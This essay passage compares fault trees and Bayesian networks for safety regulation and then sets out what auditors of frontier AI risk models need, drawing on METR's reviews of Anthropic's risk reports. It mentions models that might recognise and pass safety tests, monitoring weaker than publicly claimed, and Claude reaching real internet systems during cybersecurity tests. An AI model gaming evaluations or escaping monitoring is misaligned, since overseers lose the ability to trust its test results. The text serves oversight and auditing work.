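The final report on the network states that "the use of these results to support regulatory decision-making is inappropriate". It cites incomplete knowledge of the two systems and a lack of data, much of which is proprietary. Chu and colleagues still considered the approach practical and credible. They observed that the nuclear industry accepts expert elicitation for earthquakes but doubts it for software, partly because the software experts seem less credible. Liu, Ma and Lane, who work at Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, have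 since written that the reliability of digital systems remains difficult to quantify because operating experience is limited and conventional PRA represents the links between hardware and software poorly.

### Networks underneath fault trees

Brookhaven's network supplies a probability for one event in a plant's fault trees and was never meant to replace them. Hybrid causal models extend this arrangement to a whole risk assessment, with event sequence diagrams at the top, fault trees below them and Bayesian networks at the bottom for human and organisational causes. The FAA commissioned a model of this kind in the 2000s. In shipping, Trucco, Cagno and colleagues (2007) combined a fault tree for a collision at sea with a network that represents the shipowner, shipyard, port and regulator.

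A regulator who is used to fault trees can still read the cut sets and importance measures of a hybrid model, but the join between the two parts needs checking. Suppose the misuse tree takes its probabilities from the network with the common cause. If the network passes up only 0.10 for the filter and 0.20 for monitoring, the AND gate multiplies them and gets 0.02, as if the common cause did not exist. The program has to calculate the whole tree once for new techniques and once for familiar ones, then average the results:

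P(T) = 0.10 × 0.3607 + 0.90 × 0.0125 ≈ 0.0473

The same mistake would be much worse for two reactor protection channels that run the same program, because one design flaw could disable both. EPRI, the utilities' research body, told the subcommittee in 2014 that analysts could model digital components much like analogue ones, provided they allowed for the high rate of common-cause failure from shared software.

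Human reliability is another natural place for a network. SPAR-H, a method developed for the NRC, starts with a probability of 0.01 that an operator misdiagnoses a problem and multiplies it by a factor for each adverse condition. High stress doubles it and poor procedures multiply it by five, so the two together give 0.10. Researchers have redrawn SPAR-H as a Bayesian network in which the conditions are variables. An analyst who knows that the procedures are poor, but thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance of high stress, can then calculate:

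0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.065

She can also add an arrow from shortage of time to stress, which the original method treats as separate factors. But the network uses the same multipliers, so its table is no better supported by evidence than the original method. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, also adjusts base probabilities by formula and does not use a network.

Idaho National Laboratory has brought the two problems together in a method called BAHAMAS. It uses a Bayesian network to trace software failures back to human errors during development. Because it does not need test data, it can be used before a system exists, but it also lacks the evidence that most lowered the failure probability in the SHIP example.

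### What the standards say

Standards and official guidance treat fault trees as the more established method, though they seldom make them compulsory.

| Document | Fault trees | Bayesian networks |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61025, international standard | Its whole subject, with symbols and procedure | Outside its scope |
| IEC 31010, international guide to risk assessment techniques | Described among many techniques | Described among many techniques |
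| AMC 25.1309, European guidance on certifying large aircraft | Named as a suitable analysis | Not named |
| ARP4761A, aerospace industry guidelines | Detailed guidance | No comparable guidance |

IEC 31010 includes Bayesian networks, which means only that specialists recognise the technique. Its entry on them warns that defining every interaction in a complex system is hard. IEC 61025 explains how to draw a fault tree once analysts have decided to use one or a contract or regulator requires it.

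AMC 25.1309 goes further by permitting a method in advance. The binding rule requires that a failure that would cause a catastrophe be extremely improbable. The guidance names fault trees, dependence diagrams and Markov analysis as ways to show this, but an applicant may propose another method, so aircraft certification does not strictly require fault trees. A manufacturer could use a Bayesian network without breaking the rule, but it would have to persuade the authority that the method was sound as well as the result, which is a strong reason to use a fault tree instead.

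American nuclear rules are similar. An applicant for certification of a new reactor design must describe its PRA, but the rule does not prescribe fault trees. In practice, nuclear PRA standards and peer reviewers call for them. Under the British nuclear regulator's guide, inspectors look for two kinds of evidence about a computer-based safety system: excellence in how the developers produced it, and independent checks of the finished product, such as statistical testing. The SHIP network combined the same two kinds of evidence into one probability, but a licensee can present them without a network.

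### Decisions that used a network

European railway rules let applicants estimate risk explicitly and do not prescribe a method, so a Bayesian network is allowed there too, but Britain's national model of railway risk uses fault trees and event trees. There are clearer cases of authorities using Bayesian networks in shipping and wildlife protection.

In 2006 Denmark and Norway submitted a risk analysis of electronic charts to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that regulates shipping. The analysis used a Bayesian network from DNV to estimate how many groundings the charts would prevent. In 2009 the IMO adopted a requirement for most large ships on international voyages to carry electronic charts. The network was one input to that decision, and conditions favoured its use. Ships run aground often enough for analysts to compare a model with casualty records,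 and the IMO had already published guidelines for such analyses, including how to weigh a measure's cost against the lives it saves. Member states could also examine the submission before they voted.

The US Fish and Wildlife Service had a weaker model and used it more cautiously. Before the agency listed the polar bear as threatened in 2008, government scientists built a network to forecast how sea ice loss would affect bear populations. Its probability tables came from one expert's judgment. The agency described the network as preliminary and relied on the general direction of its results, which agreed with other evidence, rather than on its probabilities. Opponents challenged the model in court, but the judges upheld the listing.

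## What an auditor of a frontier AI risk network needs to see

Opponents of the polar bear listing could challenge the government's network in court. But developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, keep much of the evidence about their safeguards confidential, so the job of checking a risk network for such a model would fall mainly to auditors the developer gives access to.

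### Who audits, and under what rules

At the end of 2026, most audits of frontier developers are voluntary. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on publication and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

| Rule | What it requires or promises | Method for estimating risk |
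|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | Published frameworks and assessments of catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths | Left to the developer |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | None named |
| SB 315, Illinois, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | None named in published summaries |
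| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Risk modelling and risk estimation | "State of the art", undefined |
| White House accord, September 2026 | A voluntary pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators | None announced |

The European code comes closest to requiring a risk model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the code never defines "state of the art" and that specialists don't agree on what it is. The paper also reports no consensus on which of fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks best suits a given AI risk. The code accepts qualitative estimates as well as probabilities, so a developer can comply without a quantitative model.

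The White House pledge is even less specific. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due. Some auditors may therefore start work before they know what to audit against.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and proposes that regulators require developers to model their risks, that independent experts audit the models, and that regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. No American or European rule yet combines all three steps, so what an auditor may ask for depends mostly on a contract with the developer.

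### What METR could and could not check

The most detailed public examples of such reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, through eight claims with likelihoods stated in words. For example, it calls severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The 186-page report treats automated research and chemical and biological weapons less formally, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report.

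Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the first of these arguments for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, so they could judge whether the evidence it described supported each claim, but could not test the monitoring or read the underlying records.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

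The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring and had no way of knowing it. In the misuse network, an analyst who made this mistake might set monitoring's miss rate for new techniques at 0.50 instead of 0.80, and so estimate the probability of success at 0.039 instead of 0.055.

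In an earlier review, METR (2026) found a more ordinary mistake in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic had used a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the survey to be weak evidence even without this mistake, because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Like the Lewis committee in 1978, METR judged the quality of the argument separately from whether the conclusion was true.

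### The evaluators' access terms

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on the review before Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. OpenAI described its own terms a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

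| | METR's October review | METR inside Anthropic | Assessors inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Three METR authors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | The internal risk report | Similar to an employee's | A scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | No veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Any part | Non-public information | Confidential information |

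Anthropic's terms probably let METR see more than an agreed scope would, since a scope can leave out a system that the auditor later comes to doubt. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI has spread its embedded assessments across four organisations, so it depends less on one evaluator's judgment.

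A report can be uninformative even if the developer has no veto over it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that the company had made redactions and say whether a finding depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An auditor of a risk network should insist on the same rights, so that readers can at least tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

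### The audit file

Access to a company's offices and tools doesn't help much if nobody has written down how the risk estimate was made. METR has already tried a modest version of a required file. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI about GPT-5, and says that the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. For a risk network, the file would need nine items:

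| Item | Failure it would expose | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, and the decision the network serves | Someone uses an estimate made for one decision to settle another | All of it |
| Diagram, with a reason for each arrow and each important missing arrow | Two safeguards share a weakness that the network omits | The diagram, with sensitive variables grouped |
| Tables, with a parameter record for each doubtful entry | A guess looks like a measurement | Definitions and ranges |
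| Sensitivity results | One weak number or arrow decides the outcome | The results, unless they reveal a withheld entry |
| Validation results | The network agrees with its builders but not with tests or incidents | Methods and scores, without the test cases |
| Runnable files | The reported result does not follow from the tables | A copy with invented numbers |
| Change log | Someone adjusted a number or a limit after seeing the result | Dates and reasons |
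| Dissent | An average hides an objection to the model | The objections, without names if the experts prefer |
| Fault-tree or scenario summary | A route to harm is missing, or a gate is wrong | A version in broad terms |

The purpose comes first because a network can be good enough for one decision and misleading for another. Suppose the builders of the misuse network wanted only to decide whether to buy the extra safeguard, and left out stolen staff credentials, which the safeguard would not affect. If 3 per cent of attempts succeed that way, independently of the rest, the true probability of success is:

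1 − (1 − 0.0473) × (1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.076

The safeguard is still worth buying, so the omission did not make the original decision wrong. But a regulator with a limit of 0.05 would wrongly approve the service based on the 0.0473 figure. Jackson and colleagues warn that many AI risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so their results are closer to lower bounds. Such results may be acceptable for ranking safeguards, but they are a poor basis for declaring a risk tolerable.

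An auditor can't demand a reason for every missing arrow in a large network. The important ones are between events in the same minimal cut set. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence throughout, and they doubt this is justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. The auditor should also ask whether any two safeguards share an underlying AI model, logs or training examples.

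The parameter records and the sensitivity table let the auditor choose which numbers to investigate, and the runnable files let her recalculate the result in a second program. For validation, she needs the failed tests as well as the successful ones, because if the operator tried three ways of simulating attacks and reported only the one in which monitoring did best, the record for that entry would still look sound.

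The change log has to cover limits as well as estimates. If the limit is 0.05, as before, and the network first gives 0.055, an operator can get under the limit by lowering monitoring's miss rate for new techniques from 0.80 to 0.65, which gives 0.047, or by raising the limit to 0.06. Either change may be justified, but the auditor needs to see who made it, when and on what evidence. Anthropic's August report lists revised thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons near the front, so a reader at least knows to ask about them.

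The file should record dissent because some disagreements, like expert E's about the attacker's skill, are not about any single number. Disagreement can also remain after reviewers agree on the level of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A file with only the agreed estimate would omit METR's concern about the threshold.

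The summary is for people who know the service but not Bayesian networks, such as an engineer who runs the login system. For the misuse network, it could show that, of 10,000 attempts, about 358 get past both safeguards with a new technique, 68 get past both with a familiar one, and 50 come through an unprotected endpoint. The total is 473 because about two attempts belong to two groups. The engineer might then ask about stolen credentials. The analyst has to derive these figures from the network, because the simple tree would show only 249 successes.

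### Published and confidential parts

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training. Both reasons apply to a risk network. The operator in the example should not publish the location of its unprotected endpoints or the wording that gets past its filter. Publishing the definitions, the method and the reasons for most arrows would reveal much less.

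A developer that withholds a number also has to consider whether readers can work it out. Suppose the operator publishes the whole misuse network except p, the share of attempts that use new techniques, and reports that the probability of success is 0.0473. The published tables give:

P(T) = 0.0125 + 0.348p

Anyone can solve this for p and get 0.10. If the operator instead reports only that P(T) is between 0.03 and 0.08, p could be anything from about 0.05 to 0.19. An auditor who has seen the exact value can confirm that the range is right and say whether every value in it would lead to the same decision.

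METR's reviews offer a model for dividing the evidence. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR received a fuller version of Anthropic's report than the public one, and it listed public and non-public evidence under separate headings (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that companies could copy each other's methods, scientists without a stake in faster development could join the discussion, and outsiders could judge whether the evaluators did good work. The last reason matters most for auditing, since developers choose their own evaluators and grant them access. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, concedes that there are limits to what can be published. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods in an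 appendix but left out the prompts and the code.

### Objections to the file

A complete file would be expensive, and participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe feared that AI risk modelling and evaluation already had too few resources to keep up. The developer can save money by using a sensitivity analysis to find the entries that could change the decision, and keeping full records only for those. But the analysis can't identify causes that the network omits, so the developer should spend some of the savings on an outside search for them.

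Preparing a file for an auditor can also reveal gaps in the evidence. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems on the internet, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission only while assembling material for METR.

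A second worry is false precision. Jackson and colleagues warn that a detailed model built on sparse evidence can seem more accurate than it is, and that its conclusions may change a great deal as its inputs vary within plausible ranges. If they do, the sensitivity results will show it, and the auditor should report that the network can't settle the question. Stating likelihoods in words avoids spurious decimals but can hide a larger problem, such as treating dependent evidence as independent. Anthropic supports its claim about unnoticed misalignment partly with experience of earlier models and partly with tests of the current ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of such misalignment start at 1 to 4 and that each kind of evidence divides them by five. If the two are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 100, or about 1 per cent. If both depend on tests that a misaligned model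 could recognise and pass, the second adds nothing, and the probability is about 5 per cent. "Very unlikely" could describe either figure. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, but a reader can't calculate how much that would matter.

The file would also be valuable to attackers, who target auditors too. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key it used for public AI models. In May, they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The confidential file would be safest on the developer's computers, where METR's staff at Anthropic already work. The auditor should be able to install her own software there, because otherwise she would be checking the developer's calculation with the developer's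 program.

The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, just over 16 weeks later. The evidence may also get worse as models improve, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

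An operator can update a network in parts. If it replaces its monitoring system, it has to re-estimate only the table for monitoring, unless the new system shares a weakness with the filter. The auditor can also assess the whole company periodically instead of assessing each model, an approach METR (2026) considered more promising in a June 2026 progress report. METR had tried this earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four weeks. Neither partial updates nor periodic assessments help if a new model creates a route to harm that the diagram doesn't contain, so the file should name the events, such as a new capability or a serious incident, after which nobody may rely on the old estimate.

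In the misuse example, the probability that an attempt gets past both safeguards is 0.02 in the simple fault tree and 0.0425 in the network. The extra safeguard is worth buying only above 0.033, so the simple tree leads to the wrong decision. A tree with separate branches for new and familiar techniques gives the right answer, and with only one common cause it is probably the better document for an auditor. A developer should have to show that a network changes the decision, or avoids an unmanageable number of branches, before asking reviewers to learn to read one.

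Others would prefer a qualitative safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Jackson et al. and Touzet et al. reply that a safety case is not meant to cover every scenario or estimate likelihoods, and that it should take its evidence from a risk model. Both groups develop such models, so they have an interest in this answer. It is convincing for misuse, where an operator can run thousands of test attempts, but much less so for misalignment. Cotra thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, and that investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. Where no tests support the entries in a network's probability tables, those entries would mostly be guesses, and a written argument with its evidence, assumptions and dissent attached would give the auditor more to examine.
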